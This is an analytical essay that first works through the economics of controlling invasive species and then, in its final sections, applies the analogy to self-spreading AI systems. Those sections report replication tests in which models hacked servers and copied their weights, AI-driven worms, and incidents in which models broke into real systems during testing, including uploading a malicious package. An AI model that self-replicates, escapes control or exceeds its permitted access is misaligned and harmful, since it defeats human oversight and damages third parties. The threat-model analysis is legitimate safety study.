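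The rule also assumes that control prevents either all the remaining damage or none of it, that the invader does not return after a success, and that a decline prevents all of K. It treats a certain loss of $5 million as no worse than a 10% chance of losing $50 million, although a small reserve might not survive the larger loss. C has to include any harm that control does to other species. The rule compares acting now with never acting, so it leaves out the value of learning more before deciding.

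The calculation also assumes that control does not change p, which Blossey would dispute for garlic mustard. If a failed effort reduces the chance of a decline from p to q, acting costs an extra (1 − s) × (p − q) × K on average, so evidence that control can prolong an invasion matters most where control is likely to fail. If failure cut the chance from 80% to 40%, the early effort would cost an extra $2 million, reducing its average gain from about $8.5 million to $6.5 million. The late effort would cost an extra $18 million, almost doubling its average loss from $19 million to $37 million.

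### How well control works

The chance of success in the rule is easy to overestimate. *Prioritizing management actions for invasive populations* (Kerr, Baxter and colleagues, 2016) examined methods such as herbicide, hand-pulling and burning for 14 invasive plants in five countries. It combined models of each plant's life cycle with experimental results and managers' estimates of how well the methods work. The median method cut the population growth rate λ by 48%, but only 66% of the methods brought it below 1.

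A 48% cut in λ makes a population shrink only if λ was below about 1.9. If λ was 2.5, it falls to 1.3 and the population keeps growing, but takes about 18 years to increase a hundredfold instead of five. That delay may be worth the money if it protects a neighbouring valley, but the manager has to keep paying for it. Kerr and colleagues assumed that people apply each method thoroughly enough to achieve its stated effect and that it has no later side effects on the plant's growth, so results in the field may be worse. They left out biological control, which can have a large initial cost and take much longer to work.

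Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) give several reasons why control of established invaders often disappoints. Introduced crayfish hide in burrows, and traps catch some sizes more easily than others. As their numbers fall, the survivors become harder to catch and reproduce more successfully. Japanese knotweed can regrow from a piece of underground stem weighing a few grams, so digging or cutting can spread it. These underground stems can grow more than two metres deep, which makes complete removal expensive and destructive.

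The published record may also make control look better than it is. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues say that managers rarely report failures in the scientific literature and that researchers seldom compare control with doing nothing. Without that comparison, a manager can mistake a spontaneous decline for a success. If half the untreated populations of some invader shrank within five years, and half the treated ones did too, control would appear to work half the time even though it had no effect. The s in the rule should include only successes that would not have happened without control.

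However, eradication methods improve over time. Veitch and Clout report that by the early 2000s, conservation workers in New Zealand were removing Norway rats from islands of up to 11,000 hectares, more than a thousand times the size of the first islands they cleared about 40 years earlier. An eradication that is unlikely to succeed today may therefore become more likely to succeed later, especially for mammals on islands.

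### Harm from control and limited budgets

Control can also harm the species it is meant to protect. In the study by Kerr and colleagues, 80% of the managers who explained their choice of method mentioned effects on other species or the surroundings. The study's measures of cost, effectiveness and plant growth did not include these effects, so a method that ranks well on all three may still be a poor choice.

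Accidental deaths of native animals during eradication have to be weighed against the benefits that follow. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, traps set for introduced possums killed 181 birds, about 70 of them kererū, a native pigeon. After workers removed the possums and later the rats, the forest recovered substantially and kererū became up to six times as abundant. Veitch and Clout regard some accidental deaths as acceptable if eradication succeeds and the affected species will recover quickly. Such deaths are harder to justify when success is unlikely, because a failed attempt brings little benefit.

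Delay can also increase the suffering of the invading animals. When animal welfare campaigners stopped the eradication of a small population of grey squirrels in Italy, Veitch and Clout predicted that later control would kill many more squirrels than the eradication would have. That prediction assumes that people will try to control the larger population. If they leave it alone, the harm falls on trees, crops and native wildlife instead.

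Even control that passes the rule's test may not be the best use of a limited budget. In the earlier example, one late effort costs as much as 20 early ones. If no population is expected to decline on its own, the late effort prevents an average of $5 million in losses, and the 20 early ones prevent about $900 million, provided there are 20 small populations that each pose the same threat. A manager with $20 million should control the small populations and leave the widespread one alone, even if a better chance of success made the late effort worth $25 million.

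Acting early is hard in practice because the benefits are slow to appear. *The value of looking ahead*, a 2026 study of the mountain pine beetle in North America, compares reacting to the beetle's spread with planning several years ahead. Planning slows the spread more in the long term, but managers may see no immediate benefit from switching to it. Someone who judges programmes by each year's results could cut the more effective one.

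### When deferral is the cheaper policy

Waiting can be cheaper than acting early, even when the invader is still scarce and nobody expects it to decline. *Miconia calvescens* is a shrubby tree that has invaded forests in Hawaii. *Control of Invasive Species*, an economic study, compares policies for managing it by adding the cost of removing trees to the cost of the damage done by those that remain, including a reduction in the water that reaches aquifers. The cheapest policy on Oahu, Maui and the island of Hawaii was to reduce the population, but on Kauai it was to let the population grow to a larger, steady size before spending anything on control.

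This can happen when scarce trees are expensive to find. Suppose crews search 1,000 hectares of forest at $50 a hectare. Finding each invasive tree costs $5,000 if there are ten of them, but only $50 if there are 1,000. If ten scattered trees do little damage and eradication is unrealistic, it can be cheaper to let the population grow and then hold it steady. The California infestations were different because most of the small ones covered so little ground that crews could search it repeatedly and eradicate them.

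The result for Kauai supports delaying control, but not because the trees will disappear. Managers would still have to start paying for control once the population reached the planned size, and they would have to keep counting the trees to know when it did.

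## Keeping the option to act later

The decision rule in the previous section compares acting now with never acting. A manager can also wait, learn more about the invader and then decide. Waiting is attractive when control is irreversible, because nobody can recover the money spent on a barrier or recall a released predator. Economists call the gain from postponing such a commitment "option value". It can justify waiting even when nobody expects the invader to decline.

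### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose a manager can stop an invader for good by building a $6 million barrier, and the invader is equally likely to cause $20 million of damage or none. Doing nothing costs $10 million on average, so a manager following the simple rule would build the barrier now. But if a year of fieldwork would show whether the invader is dangerous, a manager who waits pays the $6 million only if it is, which comes to $3 million on average. The option value is therefore $3 million, before subtracting the cost of the fieldwork and any damage during the year.

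According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost–benefit analysis, delay has this kind of value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and the decision-maker can learn something by waiting. If the fieldwork could not distinguish a dangerous invader from a harmless one, the manager would gain nothing by waiting a year. This is a problem for anyone waiting to see whether an invader will decline, because counts usually confirm a lasting bust only years after it begins.

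Option value is also smaller if the manager can stop control early. Suppose a trapping programme works as well as the barrier and costs $1.2 million a year for five years. Starting now and cancelling after a year if the invader proves harmless costs $3.6 million on average, only $0.6 million more than waiting. Starting now is therefore cheaper overall if the first year of trapping prevents more than $0.6 million of damage on average.

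Waiting can be irreversible too. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where delay allows warming that nobody can undo, although the money spent on cutting emissions is also gone for good. With an invader, waiting keeps the money available but may end the chance of eradication. In the barrier example, building now is cheaper on average if there is more than a 43% chance that a barrier built a year later wouldn't work, despite what the manager could learn in the meantime.

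Few estimates exist of how large option value is in practice. The OECD cites a study of forest clearance in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than conventional questions, such as how to value the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. If the same holds for invasive species, a better estimate of the damage will usually help a manager more than a precise calculation of what delay is worth.

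### Five invaders and two kinds of policy

Sims and Finnoff (2013), in *When is a “wait and see” approach to invasive species justified?*, developed a model of how far an invader should spread before a manager commits to control. Sims, Finnoff and Shogren (2016), in *Bioeconomics of invasive species*, applied it to five species. The range, x, is the distance in kilometres from the place of introduction to the edge of the invaded area. It changes according to

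dx = r₀ dt + v dz

where r₀ is the average rate of spread, v is the volatility (written s in the paper) and dz is a random shock. Over a full year, the range grows by r₀ kilometres on average, with a standard deviation of v kilometres. The Japanese beetle, for example, spreads by an average of 9.1 km a year, but in about a third of years the distance is either less than 0.5 km or more than 17.6 km.

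The damage per year depends on the range:

D = D₀ × e^(γ(x − x₀))

Sims and colleagues start each invasion at a range (x₀) of 0.5 km out of a possible 1,784 km, with damage (D₀) of $5,000 a year. They set γ, the rate at which damage grows with distance, at 0.002, so damage doubles with every 347 km of spread and reaches about $177,000 a year when the invader fills its potential range.

Using control to slow an invader's spread has a one-off cost that rises with the square of the reduction in speed, so slowing it by 20% costs four times as much as slowing it by 10%. Stopping it completely would cost between $736,000 and $75 million, depending on the species.

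The researchers compare two kinds of policy. An irreversible one happens once and lasts indefinitely, such as releasing a biological control agent or permanently separating two river systems. An adjustable one, such as a quarantine, can be cancelled to recover part of its cost and reinstated later. The table shows how far each species should spread before control begins, assuming that γ is known and constant. The waiting times are simple calculations based on the average rate of spread.

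| Species | Average spread, r₀ (km a year) | Volatility, v | Irreversible policy: start at | Approximate wait | Adjustable policy: start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bighead carp | 8.6 | 28.0 | 405 km | 47 years | 0.56 km |
| Japanese beetle | 9.1 | 8.6 | 350 km | 39 years | 0.56 km |
| Silver carp | 18.3 | 25.7 | 424 km | 23 years | 0.56 km |
| Muskrat | 21.8 | 18.3 | 442 km | 20 years | 0.56 km |
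| Cereal leaf beetle | 87.0 | 50.9 | 0.56 km | None | 0.56 km |

A threshold of 0.56 km means acting at once, because even the slowest species would cover the extra 0.06 km in a few days. Managers should therefore start immediately against all five invaders if they can adjust the policy, but only against the cereal leaf beetle if the policy is irreversible.

The difference in speed explains why. At its average rate, the Japanese beetle takes 39 years to reach 350 km, by which time it does only about $10,000 of damage a year. The cereal leaf beetle covers the same distance in four years and fills its whole potential range in about 20.

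The adjustable policies are also milder than the irreversible ones for every species except the cereal leaf beetle. Against the Japanese beetle, the best adjustable policy slows the spread by about 10% and the best irreversible one by about 18%. By the model's cost formula, those reductions cost roughly $8,700 and $26,000, compared with $820,000 to stop the beetle completely, so the measure worth taking at once is small and cheap.

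Sims and colleagues conclude that a wait-and-see approach is hard to justify in most cases, because few control measures are completely irreversible. That conclusion depends on how much money a manager can recover by cancelling a measure. A quarantine that needs a large, unrecoverable upfront payment would be more like the irreversible policy, even if officials could lift it later.

### How far to trust the thresholds

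Some of the paper's summaries do not match its results. Sims and colleagues say the invaders worth waiting on are those that spread slowly and with little uncertainty. Yet the bighead carp's volatility is more than three times its average spread, making its spread the least predictable of the five relative to its speed. They also say that the threshold for irreversible control is lower when spread is more predictable relative to its speed. But the muskrat has the highest threshold, even though its spread is the second most predictable by that measure.

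The paper also reports that uncertainty about damage has a minimal effect on timing, but raising that uncertainty from zero to the highest level tested moves the threshold from 350 to 526 km for the Japanese beetle and from 405 to 657 km for the bighead carp. The results support a simpler conclusion, that irreversible control should be delayed for the four slower species but not for the fastest. Because only one of the five species is fast, the results cannot show at what speed waiting stops being worthwhile.

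Option value is only part of the reason to wait. Suppose the Japanese beetle's spread were perfectly predictable and money earned 4% a year. Delaying the $26,000 policy by a year would save about $1,040 in interest. It would also leave the beetle 1.6 km further ahead from then on, adding later damage with a present value of about $640. Waiting would be cheaper even with nothing to learn, because the early damage is so small.

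The model also favours waiting because it bases the cost of control on the invader's potential range rather than the area already invaded. Slowing the beetle by 18% costs the same at 1 km as at 350 km, but in the California weed records, large infestations cost far more to eradicate than small ones. The thresholds would be lower if control became more expensive as the invader spread, and lower still if early action could eradicate it. A manager should therefore not apply the 350 km threshold to a beetle population that a crew could still eradicate.

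### Adding a spontaneous decline

The long waits in the table do not depend on an expected population decline, because the model of Sims and colleagues does not include spontaneous decline. The edge of the range can retreat by chance, and for the bighead carp the probability is about 38% in any one year and 17% over ten years. But on average the range always grows, and once an invader has filled it, the damage stays at its maximum.

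A simple way to account for possible decline is to give the invader a constant chance, h, of disappearing for good each year. Damage in a future year then counts only if the invader has survived until then, which has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4%, damage of $100,000 a year that would otherwise be permanent is equivalent to a loss today of $2.5 million if h is zero, $2 million if h is 1%, and about $417,000 if h is 20%.

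A manager might assume an h of roughly 1% if a quarter of such populations collapse within 30 years. An h of 20%, which implies an average wait of five years, better fits a tawny crazy ant population that carries the parasite. The general record of declines would therefore change the case for control only modestly, but a positive test for the parasite could change it greatly.

A possible decline also makes irreversible spending riskier. Delaying a $1 million barrier by a year saves $40,000 in interest at 4%. If h is 1%, there is also a one in 100 chance that the manager will never need the barrier, which adds $10,000 to the average saving. If h is 20%, the addition is $200,000. The effect is smaller for a programme that can be cancelled, because the manager can stop spending when the invader disappears. An expected decline is therefore a better reason to postpone a permanent barrier than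 to postpone trapping.

These savings depend on the manager noticing the collapse. If confirming it takes seven years, they may build the barrier against a population that is already disappearing. A test for a known cause of collapse, by contrast, gives an answer almost at once. It justifies delaying control until the result arrives, but a negative result gives no reason to keep waiting.

For the cereal leaf beetle, an h of 1% would probably not change the decision to act immediately, because the beetle fills its potential range in about 20 years and would have only an 18% chance of disappearing in that time.

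Even if an invader declines locally, there is still reason to slow its spread. If old patches recover from the invasion while new ones form, as may happen with garlic mustard, damage depends on the area currently infested rather than on the whole range. Total damage is then lower than the model predicts, but new patches at the edge still cause it. The manager could leave the centre alone and spend the money at the edge.

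### When most populations shrink but the average grows

*Managing exotic pests under uncertainty* (Saphores and Shogren, 2005) considers a pest whose density rises and falls at random. In the main example, it grows by about 8% a year on average, and each treatment has a fixed cost and kills 99% of the pests. The manager can repeat it as often as necessary. Damage rises with the square of density, so twice as many pests do four times the harm.

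Saphores and Shogren derive the density at which the manager should treat. With their central values, including a discount rate of 8%, the formula simplifies to about √(0.08 × (1 + 12.5σ²)), where σ is the volatility of the population. The threshold is 0.28 units of density for a pest that grows steadily (σ = 0) and 0.57 for one with a σ of 0.5. The manager should tolerate about twice the density before treating the more volatile pest because, they argue, large random swings often bring numbers down without treatment.

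The same equation shows why a high chance of decline can be misleading. If many populations start at 100 and have a σ of 0.5, about two thirds will be smaller after 20 years, and the median will be about 41. The average, however, will be almost 500, because a few populations grow enormously. Since damage rises with the square of density, those few cause most of it.

Ignoring every population would usually be the right choice for any one of them, but it would lead to heavy losses overall. A manager who monitored them all and treated only those that crossed the threshold would avoid the worst outbreaks and most unnecessary treatments. This supports monitored waiting, but only if the manager counts often enough to catch the outbreaks.

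The declines in this example are fluctuations rather than lasting busts. The general model allows a pest to die out naturally, but the worked example does not. The example also puts no upper limit on the population, which exaggerates the largest outbreaks.

Saphores and Shogren also ask how much a manager should spend on studying a new pest before being able to treat it. They find that the best amount rises with uncertainty about how long the study will take, because the pest keeps multiplying in the meantime. A manager who waits to learn more should therefore be prepared to pay for faster research.

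### A short wait for the hemlock woolly adelgid

The hemlock woolly adelgid is an Asian insect that kills hemlock trees in eastern North America. *An Options Based Bioeconomic Model for Biological and Chemical Control* (Marten and Moore, 2010) models an infestation in western North Carolina, where managers can release predatory beetles, apply insecticide or do both. It simulates 10,000 possible 50-year histories, each starting with adelgids at 5% of the largest population the forest could support.

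At 5%, waiting was the cheapest policy. But the manager in the model kept watching and released beetles as soon as the numbers of adelgids and beetles crossed a threshold. In one simulated history, the releases came in years 3, 4 and 28. None of the histories with a prompt response required insecticide.

Marten and Moore then prevented the manager from acting until the adelgids reached 50% of carrying capacity, as might happen if nobody noticed them or funding came late. In the example they show, the adelgids took 11 years to reach that level. By their damage formula, the adelgids cause losses of about $25,000 a year at 5% of carrying capacity and $2.5 million a year at 50%. For many years after control began, expected damage stayed higher than it would have been with a prompt response.

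Releasing beetles is a form of biological control, which Sims and colleagues treat as irreversible, but the wait in Marten and Moore's model is short. A release costs little compared with the damage it prevents, and the manager can add more beetles later. Marten and Moore also assume that the beetles cannot survive on native insects and so never become pests. If that were in doubt, the manager would have more reason to study the beetles before releasing any. The adelgids in the model also do not decline on their own, and without predators they tend to increase until they reach carrying capacity.

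### Where monitored waiting fits

In all three models, waiting means being ready to act at a particular threshold. In practice, managers must decide which populations they can safely watch. In their 2026 article on the limits of invasion management, Haubrock and colleagues sort established populations into four states by spread and impact.

| Spread | Visible impact | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
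| Limited | Low | Monitor, or eradicate as a precaution |
| Limited | Clear | Eradicate if possible, and reduce existing damage |
| Extensive | Low | Contain, and block the routes by which it spreads |
| Extensive | Clear | Contain, protect the most valuable places and reduce damage |

Monitored waiting best suits populations whose spread and impact are both low. These are also among the easiest to eradicate, so a manager needs a good reason to watch one instead of removing it. For example, removal might harm a rare native plant, or the species might have a record of collapsing in similar places.

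Haubrock and colleagues advise against leaving a widely spreading population alone even when it causes no obvious harm, because its effects may be delayed, indirect or unmeasured, and it may become harmful on reaching a more sensitive habitat. Populations can also move from one state to another as the environment changes or people carry them to new places, so managers have to keep checking which state a population is in.

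### Objectives and comparison sites

A plan for monitored waiting should begin with an objective specific enough for a manager to tell when waiting has failed. Haubrock and colleagues suggest naming the native species to protect, a maximum level for the invader, the period covered and a limit on yearly spending. For an introduced shrub, the objective might be to keep it below 300 plants and prevent any loss of a rare orchid for ten years, while spending no more than $5,000 a year.

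Haubrock and colleagues complain that researchers seldom compare control with doing nothing, and their complaint applies equally to waiting. Someone who leaves every patch alone may see the shrub decline but will not know whether treating it would have protected more orchids.

Managers can separate the effect of control from natural decline by measuring treated and untreated patches before and after treatment. If treated patches fall from an average of 100 plants to 40, while similar untreated ones fall from 100 to 60, then 40 of the 60 plants lost per treated patch would probably have gone anyway. Without the untreated patches, a manager would credit control with removing all 60. Choosing at random which patches to treat makes it less likely that the two groups differed from the start.

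Such a trial also weakens one argument for waiting, because a manager can learn by acting. Helmstedt, Holden and colleagues note in *How monitoring matters for nature conservation* that most organisations prefer to learn while acting because delay is risky. If a manager would learn more from treating half the patches than from watching all of them, the chance to learn is not a reason to postpone control everywhere. Treating only some patches works for digging or trapping, but not for releasing a predator that could spread to the untreated ones.

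According to Helmstedt and colleagues, formal studies have found that money spent on monitoring rarely benefits conservation more than the same amount spent on direct management. They suggest collecting more data only while it could still change the decision. Counting a patch won't help with that decision if the manager would leave it alone whatever the counts showed. If counting it for ten years would cost more than removing it safely, removal is the better use of money.

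### Setting the trigger

The NSW Department of Planning and Environment's *Setting trigger points for evidence-based threatened species management* (2022) is a guide to deciding in advance when to intervene. Although it was written for managers responding to declines in threatened species in New South Wales, Australia, much of its advice also suits managers responding to growing invasive populations. It defines a trigger point as a value that, once crossed, sets off an intervention managers have already chosen.

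The guide recommends setting triggers separately for each site and planning for the worst case as well as the likely one. A low trigger might lead to more frequent surveys and a higher one to removal. The guide also recommends measuring the species that managers want to protect. In the shrub example, a fall in orchid numbers should prompt action even if the shrub has not reached its limit. The shrub trigger is still useful because it may give warning before the orchids decline.

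The population size that should trigger control depends on how large the population can get before control stops being feasible. Suppose volunteers can eradicate up to 1,000 shrubs, and the population grows by 50% a year. The manager counts once a year and would need another year to raise money for the work. A population just below the trigger at one count can grow by half before the next, and by half again before work starts. The trigger should therefore be a population of no more than 1,000/1.5², or about 444 shrubs. If surveyors find only 70% of the plants, this corresponds to a count of about 310.

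Having the money ready would let the manager wait longer without giving up the chance of eradication. If work could begin within a month of the count, the trigger could rise to about 450. Haubrock and colleagues make a similar point about official lists of species likely to invade, which do not reduce harm unless someone can pay for a response. They cite a recently created rapid-response fund for invasive species in Europe, run by the International Union for Conservation of Nature, as a model.

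Counting errors can cause false alarms. Suppose a population stays at 100 plants, but the yearly counts have a standard deviation of 30. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of ten counts will exceed 150. Using a three-year average reduces that chance to less than 2%, but it delays the response to real growth. If the population grows by 50% a year from 100, the average does not pass 150 until the third count, when there are already 225 plants. Repeating a high count within a few weeks would avoid most false alarms without such a long delay.

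Anyone waiting for a decline also needs a deadline. If they expect the shrub population to halve within ten years, they should record that forecast at the start, along with what they will do if it proves wrong. Otherwise they can extend the wait each time the decline fails to appear. The limit on numbers still applies in the meantime, because the shrub could become impossible to eradicate long before the ten years are up.

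### Containment while waiting

A manager can leave an established patch alone and still limit its spread by cleaning boots and machinery, stopping people from moving soil off the site and removing any seedlings that appear beyond an agreed boundary. Removing seedlings is a form of control, so this plan combines containment at the boundary with monitored waiting inside it.

These measures are easy to stop if the invader declines, like the adjustable policies that Sims and colleagues would start immediately. They also help keep eradication possible. If containment cuts the shrub's growth from 50% to 20% a year, a population of 100 takes almost 13 years to reach 1,000 instead of less than six. That gives the manager about seven more years to see whether a decline begins.

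## What could make self-spreading AI systems die out

A self-spreading AI system obtains computing power and runs further copies of itself without its developers' permission. Its population, like that of an invasive species, grows only if each copy leaves more than one successor, on average, before it stops running. "Burnout" here means that the population dies out without a deliberate effort to remove it. No such population is known to have established itself, so forecasts can't draw on past burnouts and have to start from what the copies need and how they might lose it.

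### What a copy needs

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers that determines how it responds. To act by itself, it also needs a harness, which is a program that lets it issue commands to a computer, and a prompt that gives it a goal. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on computers they control, so their models would have to steal or recreate their own weights before they could spread.

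Each copy needs a computer powerful enough to run it, usually one with GPUs, the specialised chips that run large models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent at $1–2 an hour for the single chip that a smaller open-weight model needs, and $5–8 an hour for the two that a larger one needs. A copy would cost $24–48 a day with the smaller model, or $120–192 with the larger. It could earn or steal the money, or avoid paying rent by breaking into someone else's machine.

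Copies also have to last long enough to produce successors. Owners wipe and replace machines, and security teams look for intruders. But a copy may escape notice because its activity resembles ordinary AI work, and a population spread across many owners' machines cannot be shut down from one place.

Air and colleagues summarise two earlier pieces of work that shaped how researchers think about these needs. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench divided replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, running them on new computers and persisting there. On 15 of its 20 kinds of task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds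 in 7% of independent tries would meet that standard. RepliBench also tested the skills separately rather than in sequence.

People could release a self-spreading AI system on purpose, or a system could start spreading on its own. The evidence that systems would do so on their own is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computer cluster. They also note that the UK institute reported seeing no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

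### Replication tests

By 2025 an open-weight model could copy itself in 70% of attempts if researchers gave it direct access to the other machine. Air and colleagues, at the AI safety group Palisade Research, made the model break in first. They told it to attack a server with one deliberate security flaw, copy its weights and harness there, and start the copy running. They then loaded the resulting copy and set it against another server with a different flaw. These are the results for the largest open-weight model they tested:

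| | First server | Second server | Third server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 124 | 114 | 421 |
| Model refused the task | 62% | 0% | 78% |
| Gained full control (excluding refusals) | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Produced a working copy (excluding refusals) | 19% | 9% | 6% |
| Produced a working copy (all attempts) | 7% | 9% | 1% |

Each stage used a different server, so the fall in the success rate from 19% to 6% doesn't by itself show that copies get worse over generations. Copies actually broke in more often at the later stages. The losses came afterwards, when the model had to hand over the copying to a second agent, move about 119 gigabytes of weights and start them up. At a success rate of 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one successor, or about 70 if it also refused as often as the model did at the third stage.

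A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, did better, with a 33% success rate on the first server. From one prompt, it also spread in a chain from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. That took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

These servers were easy targets because they had none of the defences that companies normally use, and the prompt told the model which server to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable GPUs.

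*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, spreads through a whole network. The worm used an open-weight model to work out a separate attack on each target. The researchers released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. In seven days it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and produced up to seven generations of copies.

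In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) multiplies the success rates for finding a flaw, exploiting it and copying the worm, and gets a chance of about 37% for a complete attack. The worm probably reached more than 37% of the network because other copies retried machines that had resisted the first attack. A population can therefore grow even if most attempts fail.

Copies on small devices in this network could not run the model, so they sent their queries to copies on machines with GPUs. If the owners had removed the worm from every GPU machine, the remaining copies could no longer have planned new attacks. A worm can therefore be less robust than the number of infected devices suggests.

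*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) examined whether copies could do without such machines. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that Zhou and Freeman's team at Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), so a 400-token answer would take about 17 minutes.

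The team separately released a worm among eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

They expect a population of small models to double in days rather than hours. If it doubled every three days, it would multiply about tenfold in ten days, which Air and colleagues give as the median time an organisation takes to detect an intrusion. Its daily growth factor (λ) would be 1.26, so people would have to remove about 21% of the copies every day to keep the population from growing.

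Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread, launched them with their own software and left the target machines open without a password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, as quoted in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). His objection applies to the forecast that such systems are months away, but the finding that a model can complete the copying steps once it has access still stands. Saxton quotes the team as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

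### Break-ins during tests in 2026

AI models have entered real computer systems without permission, but entering a system is different from establishing a population there. Anthropic has described four incidents, one of them in January 2026, in which Claude models did so during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The incidents involved seven test runs, each with between about 10 and 34 hours of active work.

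In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code. It had first tried to pay for a phone number, testing payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service instead. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. But the package was not a copy of the model, and the failed attempts to pay suggest that money may be harder for a model to get than access to computers.

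Other developers have had similar incidents. An OpenAI test agent entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a Meta model did so after a testing partner's error gave it internet access. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports that this was the third time in a few weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed another company. In a separate UK government test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

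None of these incidents is known to have produced a self-sustaining population. In Anthropic's cases, each run involved a single instance of the model, which did not try to coordinate with other agents. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The incidents are not evidence of burnout either, because no population had formed that could have died out.

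A population could still exist unnoticed somewhere else, just as spiny water fleas lived in Lake Mendota for a decade before anyone found them. Large models would be easier to notice, because moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would probably create suspicious traffic, according to experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

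### A worked example of replacement

Suppose each copy of an AI system earns $10 a day after running costs, and setting up another copy costs $200. The copies pool their earnings and spend them all on new copies. If people remove a share r of the copies each day, an average copy lasts 1/r days, earns 10/r dollars and funds 0.05/r successors.

| Copies removed each day | Average life | Successors per copy | 1,000 copies after a year |
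|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25 days | 1.25 | 37,800 |
| 5% | 20 days | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| 6% | 16.7 days | 0.83 | 26 |

When 6% of copies are removed each day, the population shrinks only because people keep removing them, though someone who saw only the number of copies might think the system was dying out on its own. If the removals stopped, the population would grow by 5% a day, and the 26 remaining copies would become 1,000 again in about 75 days. Cheaper computers could also reverse the decline. If a new copy cost $150 rather than $200, each copy would fund 1.11 successors even with 6% removed daily.

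Growth also depends on copies pooling their earnings. A copy that kept its own earnings would need 20 days to save $200, and many copies would not last that long. With 4% of copies removed each day, the average copy would then fund only about 0.8 successors, so the population would shrink.

In this example, burnout means that the copies fail or run short of money by themselves. Suppose nobody tries to remove them, but 2% stop each day because machines break or their owners replace them. With a surplus of $10 a day, the population would still grow by about 3% a day. If the surplus fell to $3, new copies would replace only 1.5% of the population each day, and the population would decline spontaneously, halving in about 138 days.

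### Costs and newer competitors

The system's surplus could shrink because its earnings fall or its rents rise. The resulting decline is spontaneous if the market causes it, but counts as control by others if banks and customers learn to refuse the system's business.

A shortage of money may only shrink the population. Suppose a certain kind of work brings in $10,000 a day across all copies, and each copy costs $40 a day to run. The work can support 250 copies, or 125 if the running cost doubles. As copies shut down, the income is split among fewer of them, so the decline slows and then stops. Something similar can happen when an overcrowded animal population crashes and its food supply recovers. A shortage of money ends the whole population only if even the last few copies can't cover their costs.

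The cost of renting AI chips may rise a great deal. Clark reports an argument by the writer Dwarkesh Patel that if one advanced chip could do a software engineer's work, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the current price. AI copies that could do only low-paid work would then shut down because they couldn't afford the rent, but a copy as capable as the engineer could still afford it.

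Copies that run on stolen machines are much less exposed to these costs. Guan and colleagues point out that their worm's operator pays nothing extra for each new infection, because the machine's owner bears the cost. Higher prices might give owners a reason to check what their chips are doing, but if owners then removed the copies, that would be human control rather than a decline on its own.

Newer models could take customers or vulnerable machines from older ones, and models are improving quickly enough to make this plausible. In the tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, installed a working copy of an open-weight model in 6% of attempts, while Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so in 81%. If legitimate services drove an older self-spreading system out of the market, its copies could die out without intervention, at least those that rent the computers they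 run on.

If the newer system also spreads without permission, the change resembles quagga mussels replacing zebra mussels, and the harm continues or grows. The old system could even cause the change itself. Air and colleagues mention that an agent might replace its own model with another. The old weights would then disappear while the population continued with new ones, and anyone counting only copies of the old model would record a burnout even though the problem had not ended.

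Defenders might also release AI agents to attack self-spreading systems. Clark suggests that people may need such agents as "white blood cells" for the internet. Any decline they caused would be the result of deliberate control, even if no person removed copies by hand.

### Patches and closed accounts

A patch is a software update that fixes a security flaw. Patching is control when people write and install patches to stop the system. Routine updates are harder to classify. If people install them for other reasons and the system dies out as a result, the decline meets the definition of burnout, but it still depends on people continuing to write and install updates.

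Patches have stopped ordinary worms because each worm carries a fixed set of attacks. The 2017 worm WannaCry encrypted data on hundreds of thousands of systems within days, although a patch had been available for months. Guan and colleagues designed their worm to find different ways into different machines, so that closing one flaw would leave other routes. It also used public security notices to exploit three flaws that became known after its model's training had ended, so notices that tell owners what to fix can also help such a system attack.

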